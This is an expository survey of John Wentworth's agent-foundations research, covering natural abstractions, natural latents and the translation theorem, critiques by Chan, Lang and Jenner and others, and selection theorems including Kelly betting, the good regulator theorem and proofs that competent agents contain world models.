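Chan, Lang and Jenner break the two hypotheses, and a background assumption, into nine claims.

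| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Descriptions far smaller than the world can still predict it well |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems draw their abstractions from one fairly small pool of information |
| 1b | The abstractions in the pool are roughly separate from each other and do not shade into one another |
| 1c | A general-purpose mind can learn any of them |
| 1d | Humans and machine learning models both use them |
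| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information |
| 2b | Wentworth's formal definitions capture redundancy |
| 2c | Most information in the world is not redundant |
| 2d | It is not redundant because physical interactions are local, and noise and chaos destroy most information on the way |

Claim 1b is easy to overlook. A mind could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or only some mixture of the two, such as the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature. The mixture is just as redundant as speed and temperature, since it can be worked out from any patch of the metal. Redundancy therefore can't explain why people have words for speed and temperature but none for the mixture. Claim 1c allows for differences in experience. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but can learn the concept from very few examples.

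For claim 2b, Wentworth first defined redundancy by resampling. The procedure randomly picks one of the variables that describe a system, redraws it from its distribution given all the others, and repeats both steps many times. Any information about the original state that remains in the final state must have been stored in at least two places. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident in 2b than in most of the other claims, and he later adopted a different definition of redundancy.

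### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* gives a mathematical argument for Claim 2d. It is named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line and it usually comes out as nonsense. Call the original message M₀ and the *n*th player's version Mₙ. Each player hears only the previous player's version, so the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ), which measures in bits how much Mₙ reveals about M₀, can never rise as *n* increases. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough down the line, any remaining information about M₀ passes from player to player almost perfectly.

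Wentworth then shows what perfect transmission requires. There must be some feature of the message that stays the same from one step to the next with probability 1,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁),

and this feature must carry everything the messages still reveal about M₀. He calls it a deterministic constraint. If every player garbles the words but keeps their number, the length of the message is such a feature.

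Physical signals behave like the whispered message because interactions are local. Heat from a toaster has to cross many layers of air to reach a distant thermometer. In a box of gas, the layers are snapshots of the molecules at successive times. Every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so the uncertainty grows exponentially. Soon the only facts about the starting state that help to predict the gas are those the collisions leave unchanged, which are its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. In *The Plan* (2025), his latest yearly account of his research, Wentworth stresses that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a property of the gas and not of the observer.

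The constraint need only become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and continues. Every cut adds an independent error, so no single string preserves the original length, but the average length of each generation stays much closer to it. If each cut's error has variance σ², the 2ᵏ cuts in the *k*th generation add only σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of the average, so the total never exceeds σ², the variance of a single cut. Wentworth suspects, but has not proved, that all constraints that hold only in the limit involve this kind of averaging.

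The theorem is weaker than the gas example suggests. As one reader pointed out under the post, the conserved feature can always be the entire probability distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ), which is everything one ought to believe about the original message after hearing the *n*th version. The theorem guarantees that these beliefs eventually converge, but they may have no summary as short as a temperature. Wentworth once wrote that he had basically proved that information relevant far away has a low-dimensional summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the proofs didn't show the summary was low-dimensional, and he agreed that he had been overexcited.

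They also objected that the theorem only covers the limit of infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but from another galaxy it is a microscopic detail that noise has wiped out. Most concepts people use are like the gear's speed, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a definition that works at finite distances. A latent variable, such as the bias of a coin, explains observations in a model but is not directly observed itself. A latent Λ is a natural latent over two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

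- **Mediation.** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0. Here H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁, so either part alone is enough to determine Λ. In the approximate version, the remaining uncertainty may be as large as some small number ε.

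Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ always mediates, since someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. A constant is always redundant, since it is known without observing either variable. Meeting both conditions is hard, and many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose two switches match three-quarters of the time. Only a constant can be known with certainty from either switch alone, and knowing a constant doesn't make the switches independent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the two variables are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them.

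A coin makes a good example of an approximate one. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.7, each equally likely in advance, and someone flips it in two batches of 100. Let Λ be the bias, and let h₁ and h₂ be the number of heads in each batch. For a coin of bias *p*, the probability of a particular pair of sequences is

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ = p) = [pʰ¹(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʰ¹] × [pʰ²(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ʰ²].

One bracket depends only on the first batch and the other only on the second, so mediation holds exactly. But the batches are far from independent for someone who doesn't know the bias. That person starts by giving each flip a 50% chance of heads. After seeing 70 heads in the first batch, they give each flip in the second an almost exactly 70% chance of heads.

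Redundancy very nearly holds. The best guess from a single batch is 0.7 if more than 50 flips are heads, 0.3 if fewer are, and a random choice between the two if exactly 50 are. A coin of bias 0.3 gives more than 50 heads with probability 0.0000090 and exactly 50 with probability 0.0000130. The guess is wrong with probability 0.0000090 + ½ × 0.0000130 ≈ 0.0000155, or about once in 64,000 batches. By symmetry, the same is true for a coin of bias 0.7. The guesses from two batches of the same coin differ about once in 32,000 pairs. Seeing one batch reduces the uncertainty about the bias from 1 bit to about 0.00006 bits.

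Wentworth and Lorell's own coin can have any bias between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and they flip it in two batches of 1,000. Their redundant variable is the median of a batch, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Once one batch is known, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the other batch's median. That is roughly 900 times the figure for the simpler coin, even though each batch has ten times as many flips. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half, whose two batches can easily have different medians. Redundancy works best when the possibilities are well separated, as natural abstractions are according to claim 1b, but the definition doesn't show that real-world possibilities are well separated.

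### Translating between two minds

The definition is useful because of a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same environment. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them, so that P(X₁, X₂) is the same in both models. It also assumes that each agent has a latent, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, that mediates between the parts in that agent's model. Bob's latent is otherwise unrestricted. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. Someone who knew the value of Bob's latent could then work out the value of hers.

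To see why naturalness is enough, we can fix a value of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, because his latent mediates between them. But Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, and these two functions always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of his.

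The other direction follows because Bob may choose any mediator, including X₁ itself. If Alice's guarantee covers that choice, her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and it therefore satisfies redundancy.

In the coin example, Bob might have no concept of bias and just remember all 100 flips of the first batch. Alice's concept can still be recovered from his memory, with the tiny error computed above, but his memory can't be recovered from her concept because the bias doesn't determine the order of the flips. Translation in both directions requires both latents to be natural. Wentworth and Lorell also show that if Bob's latent mediates to within ε₁ and Alice's is redundant to within ε₂, the uncertainty about hers given his is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. For the two-valued coin, this bound is about 0.0001 bits.

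This answers much of the complaint about infinite distance, since the bounds hold for any two parts of the world. It also partly answers Chan, Lang and Jenner's 2023 criticism about formality, made when the results on redundancy had only rough proof sketches. The theorem shows that Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's model. It doesn't show that Bob uses the concept or that any training process would lead him to it, so it falls short of the universality hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that Bob often would use it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a mind with limited capacity has a reason to store it. It is also the largest variable that each part determines, so a mind that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track it.

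Like *Natural Latents*, Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* concerns which latent variables a mind should use to organise what it knows. The researchers working on these two theories overlap with those in older agent foundations research and with Wentworth's critics. Shallow Review lists Eisenstat and Leon Lang, one of Wentworth's three critics from 2023, among the co-authors of Garrabrant's paper on factored space models, an attempt to relate causes at different levels of abstraction.

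### Why a theory of agents might need abstraction

Wentworth came to study abstraction through his interest in agency. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) describes his plan as understanding agency via natural abstractions, and the interview moves from how *E. coli* bacteria find sugar and whether financial markets are agents to the mathematics of information at a distance. He also has a second programme, on selection theorems.

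The clearest argument for the connection starts with values. Economists and decision theorists describe an agent's values by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome but doesn't specify what the outcomes are. People care about high-level things, such as apples, music and their families, rather than the exact quantum state of the universe. A theory of what it means for an agent to have values therefore needs some account of high-level things and how they relate to the underlying physics.

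Embedded agents have a more general need for abstraction, because they are smaller than their environments and can't represent every detail of them. A theory of how such agents should reason must address which details to keep. Demski and Garrabrant had already listed the relation between high-level and low-level models among the problems of embedded world-models. In *The Plan*, Wentworth calls abstraction the most robust bottleneck, the problem that stops most plans that aren't doomed for other reasons. He says it holds back interpretability and the effort to clear up confusions about embedded agency, among other projects.

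Chan, Lang and Jenner found this plausible but not compelling. They noted that probability theory rests on measure theory in a similar way, yet people can do a great deal of useful probability without measure theory. Wentworth answered that he wouldn't expect the argument to convince outsiders, and that people come to see the need after trying and failing to solve problems in agent foundations. He may be right about that, but his answer offers little evidence to anyone who hasn't tried.

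Wentworth has suggested that "agency" and "optimisation" may be natural abstractions, in which case a good theory of abstraction would show researchers how to define them. But these concepts look more like mathematical ones than like "tree" or "gear". A reader gave the example of a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, where nobody could recover the number three from any one of the objects. If agency is more like a number than like temperature, redundancy across physical parts may be the wrong way to find it.

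Wentworth's plan for alignment has three steps. Researchers first understand agency and abstraction well enough to build interpretability tools that work and keep working on new systems. Next, they use the tools to look through a trained AI system's concepts for one that would make a good goal. Finally, they "retarget the search" by finding the system's general-purpose problem-solving process and pointing it at the chosen concept. Natural abstractions matter most in the second step, because if AI systems don't share human concepts, researchers may not find a suitable goal.

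In a long comment on *The Plan*, one reader objected to the last step, arguing that a mind's values are spread messily through its habits, drives and principles, so there is no single place to write a new goal. The commenter asked what it would take to edit a person so that they would spend much of 50 years alone on an island working on one chosen problem in number theory. They argued that the person would eventually ask why they were working on it, and that removing the ability to ask such questions would probably ruin their ability to do mathematics, which depends on asking what is worth pursuing.

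Another commenter replied that people can already plan for goals they don't have. When asked what they would do if they wanted something else entirely, people come up with plans nearly as good as those for their own goals. They also solve hard problems by focusing on one subproblem after another. The commenter concluded that some part of the mind must be easy to redirect. The objector agreed that this works for about ten minutes but still doubted that it would last for years, though several hours of thought had made them slightly more optimistic. The ten-minute case is good evidence that a search process can be separate from particular goals. But the plan needs that separation to last while a very capable system learns and reflects, and nobody in the exchange gave an example of that.

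### What was solved by the end of 2025

At the end of 2025, Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He and Lorell worked mostly on them in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 began looking for the next one without knowing what it would be.

He divides the subject into two approaches. The territory-first approach looks for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries the right ones, as chaos does for a gas. He considers two results of this approach, the Telephone Theorem and natural latents, established to varying degrees. He says the same of some techniques that use natural latents to split a summary into components, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit, and to group things into clusters.

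Four problems on this side are open:

- why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes joined by lines, and whether that format can express every natural abstraction
- how to represent the information that natural latents identify
- how to find the laws that relate high-level variables, such as the gas laws, from the low-level physics
- how to generate a realistic low-level state, given only the high-level description

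The mind-first approach is to train neural networks on data from the physical world, study how they represent it, and look for what different networks have in common. Wentworth would like to learn how networks store the structure of their environment before knowing what that structure is, so that researchers could then discover it by examining the networks. He says this side is much less developed, and he expects singular learning theory, or something like it, to be a necessary tool.

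### Objections

**A translation can exist but be impractical to compute.** Wentworth's results concern information, and information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Similarly, Alice's concept might be a function of Bob's that nobody could ever compute. This is a serious problem for alignment, because people want to find human concepts inside an AI system with a realistic amount of effort. Wentworth agreed entirely and said in 2023 that he was already working on it, but representation is still on his list of open problems, so the objection stands. A later reviewer similarly argued that if all minds learn the same abstractions, the theory should specify which abstractions a mind can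 learn, and with how much data and computation.

**The result depends on how one divides the world.** Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions then contain redundant information, since either one reveals the side. The system can equally be described by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, and according to Chan, Lang and Jenner, the redundancy then disappears. Wentworth replied that physics favours some descriptions because interactions are local. It therefore makes sense to divide the world into neighbouring patches, but not to mix the states of five patches far from each other. One of the critics remained doubtful, because physicists ordinarily use centres of mass even though these combine many distant particles. Locality probably excludes most strange descriptions, but it doesn't by itself ensure that Alice and Bob have settled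 on the same two parts, as the translation theorem assumes.

**Abstractions depend on the observer.** *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post from November 2024, came out of a conversation with Alex Altair and others at an agent foundations fellowship. In the debate around it, one critic asked: if examples of systems that haven't converged on the same abstractions aren't strong evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, what would be? The complaint is fair for claims about "most" or "many" cognitive systems, since nobody has listed those systems, but less fair for the theorems, which specify exactly which models they cover.

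Another version of this objection concerns the gas example. Deriving thermodynamics from the motion of molecules is the textbook case of a natural high-level description, but a critic of convergence arguments points out that it requires choosing which microscopic states to group together and assuming that the universe began in a very orderly state. Wentworth's version requires less, because energy is conserved however the states are grouped. Still, conserved quantities are unusual, and few everyday concepts have such a firm basis.

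A commenter on *The Plan* applied the same thought to diagrams. Methanol freezes at about −98°C, and no textbook has a diagram explaining why it doesn't freeze at −96°C, because the diagram would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. On this view, technical diagrams are everywhere because human minds can track only a few interacting causes, not because the world is structured that way.

**Human values may be the exception.** Concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness seem to depend on having a mind built like a human one. One commenter accepted that natural abstractions exist but thought that they would not include the concepts an alignment plan most needs. The way people's values develop as they learn and reflect also depends on how their minds are built. An AI system might therefore need a goal like "what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer". The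 commenter doubted that a system would form that concept without being taught it, or that anyone could make the concept the target of the system's search. Another reader replied that having a concept and targeting it are separate problems, and that a humanlike mind would make only the first easier. The objection doesn't affect the hypothesis for things like gears and gases. It counts heavily against the most hopeful version of the plan, in which human values are a natural abstraction, but Wentworth doesn't depend on that version. AI systems with recognisable concepts of ordinary things would still be easier to interpret.

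**The results are weaker than their descriptions suggest.** Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's agenda, studied Wentworth's work and credited him with good intuitions and a vision for solving the whole problem. But he found the technical ideas oversold, and less impressive the more closely he looked. Chan, Lang and Jenner were friendlier and glad that someone was working on abstraction, but they noted that none of the theorems implied any form of universality, or showed that abstractions are separate from each other or that they are low-dimensional. They also thought Wentworth engaged too little with existing research and left too much of the formal work to others. Wentworth had hoped a mathematician would tidy up one set of results, but none had.

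Wentworth argued in his defence that formalising too early locks in the wrong definitions, and that academic habits favour work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. The definition of natural latents gives this some support, since it eventually replaced the one based on resampling. But at least one of the earlier theorems had a faulty proof sketch, and Wentworth told the critics that another statement he had hoped to prove had an 80% chance of being false. Precise statements would have let someone find the errors sooner.

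By the end of 2025, the comments on *The Plan* were still divided. One reader thought that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts, then said the number might be closer to 1,000. The same reader compared asking for a formula for good concepts to asking for a formula for a strong economy. Another reader ranked Wentworth among the best philosophers of alignment but doubted that his mathematics had achieved much.

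### Evidence from neural networks

Wentworth has always said that the natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly empirical. In 2021 he announced a project to test it, and he said several times that year that he expected to run experiments soon. Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner could find no major test of the hypothesis. Wentworth had run some simple checks on small networks that classify handwritten digits, and most of the useful evidence came from other people.

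Some evidence supports convergence. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which learned the game by playing against itself. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) compared 78 vision models by checking whether they placed the same images close together, and found that the more capable models resembled each other more. They also compared language models with vision models, using images and their captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong alignment.

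Other experiments found large differences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, the copies' accuracies were all between 83.6% and 84.8%. On questions designed to check whether they had learned grammar, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracies ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on a problem from abstract algebra and found that the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of data.

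The BERT result is the more damaging of the two. All 100 copies had the same design and the same training examples, yet they still gave different answers about something as basic as who did what to whom. They may have been too weak, since Huh and colleagues found more agreement among stronger models. The algebra result is easier to reconcile with claim 1a, which requires only that systems learn subsets of a common pool. Different networks could have learned different subsets, although allowing for this also makes the claim harder to refute.

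AlphaZero is the strongest evidence on the other side because it learned from its own games. Most networks learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so they could pick up human concepts from the data even if those concepts were not natural. But AlphaZero learned only about chess, a small world with rules that people invented, so it is weak evidence about whether a network would come to share the concept of a tree, let alone fairness.

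### Facts for the four tests

On the question test, Wentworth's main question is when different minds will form the same concepts, which he took up to understand agency. Alice and Bob in the translation theorem are called agents, but they only make predictions, and the proof doesn't give them goals or actions.

On the rigor test, the definition of a natural latent is explicit, and the translation theorem has a full proof with error bounds. The universality hypothesis is unproven, and Wentworth treats it as an empirical question.

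The relevance of natural abstractions depends mainly on the plan to retarget the search, which specifies a problem and where a theory of abstraction would help. Nobody has carried out the plan on a working AI system, and the theory does not yet cover how neural networks represent concepts.

Research on natural abstractions has close ties to the AI alignment community. Wentworth and Lorell give their LessWrong profiles as contact details, and thank the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on risks from AI. Lang worked on the 2023 critique during a training programme for alignment researchers. Physicists outside this community who study how the everyday world emerges from quantum mechanics also look for variables that leave redundant records in many places, and one of them told Wentworth's critics about the similarity.

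Most people who discuss whether this research belongs to agent foundations say that it does. A reviewer of *The Telephone Theorem* said its ideas suggest a broader direction in agent foundations and recommended the post as a short introduction to it. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe abstraction as a bottleneck for agent foundations, which could mean that it is part of the field or only something the field needs. Soares and the other critics quoted here question the value of the results but do not argue that they belong to another field.

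## Selection theorems

Wentworth's other programme, proposed in *Selection Theorems* (2021), is to study agents by proving which properties selection processes tend to produce in them. Evolution selects for organisms that reproduce, training for network weights that score well, and markets for traders who don't go broke.

A selection theorem describes the "type signature" of the agents that do well under a given selection pressure in a broad class of environments. In programming, a function's type signature states what kind of data it takes in and returns. Wentworth extends the term to cover an agent's main parts, what passes between those parts and the environment, and how the parts relate to the physical system that implements them. In a chess program, the parts might be a tree of possible moves and a rule for scoring positions. The program takes in a board position and returns a move,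 and the tree and the rule are stored in particular regions of a computer's memory.

Most selection theorems assume some of this and derive the rest. Wentworth expects each one to answer one narrow question, and hopes that a few fundamental theorems will eventually unify them. Organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and one of his suggestions for new work is to see whether that fact can be turned into a general theorem about agents.

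A short reference page, *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, contrasts this with MIRI's approach. MIRI's researchers list the properties they want and then search for a formalism that has them, while Wentworth starts from things that already exist, such as bacteria and markets. The two methods can lead to the same result. Logical induction came from a list of desired properties, but Wentworth says in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) that it can also be viewed as a selection theorem, presumably because an exploitable reasoner would lose its money to the traders.

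### Which bettors remain

The Kelly criterion is a useful first example because it is about who survives. According to Thorp's *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1975), John Kelly proved the key results for a limited setting in 1956, and Leo Breiman proved much more general ones in 1960 and 1961.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a bettor can stake any fraction *f* of their wealth on heads at even odds, as many times as they like. A win multiplies their wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In the long run they win 60% of the bets, so their wealth grows per bet at the rate

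g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest where 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives *f* = 0.2.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Wealth after 600 wins and 400 losses, starting from $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0150 | $3.4 million |
| 20% | 0.0201 | $556 million |
| 40% | −0.0024 | 9 cents |
| 100% | No finite rate | Nothing |

The bettor who stakes 40% slowly goes broke even though every bet is in their favour. The bettor who stakes everything survives 20 bets with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Yet staking everything maximises expected money. After 20 bets it gives an average of $38 for each starting dollar, compared with $2.19 for the 20% stake. All of that $38 comes from the roughly 1 in 27,000 bettors who win every bet and turn each dollar into $1,048,576.

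If the betting continues for long enough, the people who stake 20% will own nearly all the money. But among 100,000 people who stake everything, three or four will probably survive 20 bets, and together they will have far more money than 100,000 people who stake 20%. After 100 bets, almost certainly nobody who stakes everything will have anything left. A selection theorem about the long run can therefore give the wrong answer for a process that stops early.

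The result shows little about what the survivors want, because selection depends only on how much they stake. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth will stake 20%, but someone else might stake the same amount because they copied a neighbour or picked the number arbitrarily.

Suppose instead that heads has a probability of 0.5 on half the days and 0.7 on the others. Someone who can tell the days apart will stake nothing on the first kind and 40% of their wealth on the second, and their wealth will grow at 0.041 per bet. Someone who always stakes 20% still grows at 0.020. Selection now favours bettors who have information about the coin, which is a first step towards the theorems about world models below.

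Coherence theorems use a similar setup. A bettor who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Buying neither ticket would always do better, so selection should remove the bettor's strategy. According to the theorems, the remaining strategies behave as if they maximised expected utility given some set of probabilities.

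Wentworth points out that the proofs depend on assumptions that are easy to miss, such as a resource that works like money and an agent with no internal state. Nobody can easily take money from financial markets, yet economists know that a market generally doesn't behave like a single utility maximiser. Its internal state affects its choices, and nobody can bet on that state. Wentworth replaces the single maximiser with a committee in which every member has a veto. The committee can refuse to swap apples for pears and also refuse to swap pears for apples, even with a small payment added to either offer. No single utility function fits this behaviour, but nobody can drain the committee's money. He proved this only for cases without probabilities and conjectured the rest.

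### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved that a regulator must model the system it controls, at least if the regulator is as successful and as simple as possible. Designers of controllers for complex systems often begin by building such a model, but they had generally regarded this step as optional. Conant and Ashby also concluded that a living brain, insofar as it is successful and efficient, must learn by forming models of its environment.

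In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible, so that outcomes vary as little as they can. Suppose that in one state, the regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes an action leading to z₂. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always aiming for whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, varying between them has no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator takes one action in each state. Its action is a function of the state, R = h(S), and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model.

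The proof works, but "model" is too strong a word for its conclusion, because the function *h* may be constant. A doorstop keeps a door open whatever the wind does, so its "action" is a constant function of the wind, and by this definition the doorstop is a model of the wind. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since a pilot who crashes every flight produces predictable outcomes. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator sees the state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. He suggests that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen.

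His repair has two stages. In the first, the regulator receives some data X instead of the state S itself, and maximises expected utility. If two values of X give the same probabilities P(S | X), they pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. Its action therefore depends only on these probabilities. This shows that the regulator behaves as if it calculates them, but it may work in a completely different way.

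The second stage concerns what the regulator has to remember. Suppose someone reads a long weather report, writes a note, and throws the report away. Later, a trader offers them a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If the price is always 50 cents, the note need only record whether rain is more likely than not. If the trader may ask any price, the note must distinguish a 60% chance of rain from a 70% chance, because a 65-cent ticket is worth buying only in the second case. If the note must also be as short as possible, it will record the exact probability of rain, perhaps in code, and nothing else from the report.

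Wentworth proves the general version under four conditions:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions
- information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator must store something from the first
- it stores as little information as it can while staying optimal
- the later information can pose enough different decision problems that any difference in beliefs eventually affects the right choice

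Under these conditions, the regulator stores information equivalent to P(S | X). Without the third condition, it could keep the whole weather report. Trained neural networks aren't optimal and may store much more than they need, so the theorem doesn't imply one reader's conclusion that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments, though that conclusion may be true.

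### Causal models from robust choices

Two later theorems assume broad competence instead of optimal regulation. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) show that an agent must have learned a causal model if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. A causal model is a diagram of what affects what, with probabilities attached, that can be used to predict what would happen if someone intervened.

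Their method is to find the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent bets on whether a pavement is wet and wins a prize if it is right. An experimenter announces that with probability λ he will dry the pavement, and that otherwise he will leave it alone. If the pavement is normally wet with probability *q*, it is now wet with probability (1 − λ)q. An optimal agent switches its bet from "wet" to "dry" when this falls to one half, at

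λ = 1 − 1/(2q).

A switch at λ = 0.375 therefore means that *q* is 0.8. The experimenter can then repeat the test with a nearby sprinkler forced on or off. A switch at 0.444 with the sprinkler on means the pavement is wet with probability 0.9, and a switch at 0.167 with it off means the probability is 0.6. The experimenter can infer from these bets that the sprinkler affects the pavement, and by how much. Ordinary records of wet pavements and running sprinklers would show only a correlation.

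Richens and Everitt prove that, for nearly every environment of the kind they consider, an agent's optimal choices under all such interventions and mixtures of them are enough to recover the full causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that influences the agent's utility. The exceptions are finely balanced environments, such as one with a variable that changes the spread of the results but never their average. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible, and weak causal links may be missing from the diagram. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these interventions.

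The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, although the experimenter may tell it what has changed. The agent's decision also must not affect the environment, which is true of diagnosing a patient but not of driving a car. Richens and Everitt expected that someone could remove this second restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, does so.

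### World models from general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that do act on their environment. It addresses an old dispute in AI over whether intelligent behaviour requires an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Developers have since trained many capable systems without giving them an explicit model of their environment.

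The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made of sub-goals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer alternatives, and its depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in any one of them. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, meaning that its chance of success on every goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

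One can recover a probability by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3 at each push. The robot is to push the door ten times, and it must commit at the start to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success. When *r* is 3, "at most 3" is better, with a 65% chance. An optimal robot therefore switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" at *r* = 3. Someone who sees only these initial choices can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, even if the robot never touches the door. A goal with more pushes would narrow the range.

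A less than optimal robot may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is still at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For the sticky door with δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.098 at depth 50 and 0.022 at depth 1,000. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the bound is still 0.065 at depth 1,000. An agent therefore needs accurate information about its environment to be competent at long tasks, even if it often fails.

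The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, then at depth 1,000 and δ = 0.1 the error can be as large as 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself. A very capable agent may therefore not know that a rare enough event can happen. This matters for safety because many of the events people most want an AI system to anticipate are rare.

Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from agents concerned only with the next step. Such an agent must know which action is most likely to work but not how likely, so its choices are compatible with any value of a given transition probability. This answers the doorstop problem, because an agent needs a model to pursue many different goals over many steps but not for simple control.

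They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√*n* as the agents became competent at goals of greater depth *n*. This is encouraging, but 20 states is a very small world. Recovering every transition also takes on the order of *n* goals for each combination of starting state, action and next state, or about 100,000 goals at depth 50 even in this environment.

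### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent never chooses at random, sees everything and is competent at every goal. By mid-2026, researchers had weakened all three assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that randomising doesn't prevent an agent from revealing its environment. If δ is less than one half, the error still shrinks as 1/√n. A second result requires competence only at goals with two alternatives, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. The error also shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n.

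*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes an assumption about an agent's average performance, which is more realistic than assuming a guarantee for every goal. Suppose the better side of a bet wins 75% of the time. An agent that picks the better side with probability 0.7 wins 60% of the time, which is 20% less than the 75% it could achieve. Conversely, if an agent's average shortfall on such bets is 20%, it picks the wrong side at most 30% of the time. Nayebi builds his theorems by applying this reasoning to large families of bets about what will happen after a sequence of actions.

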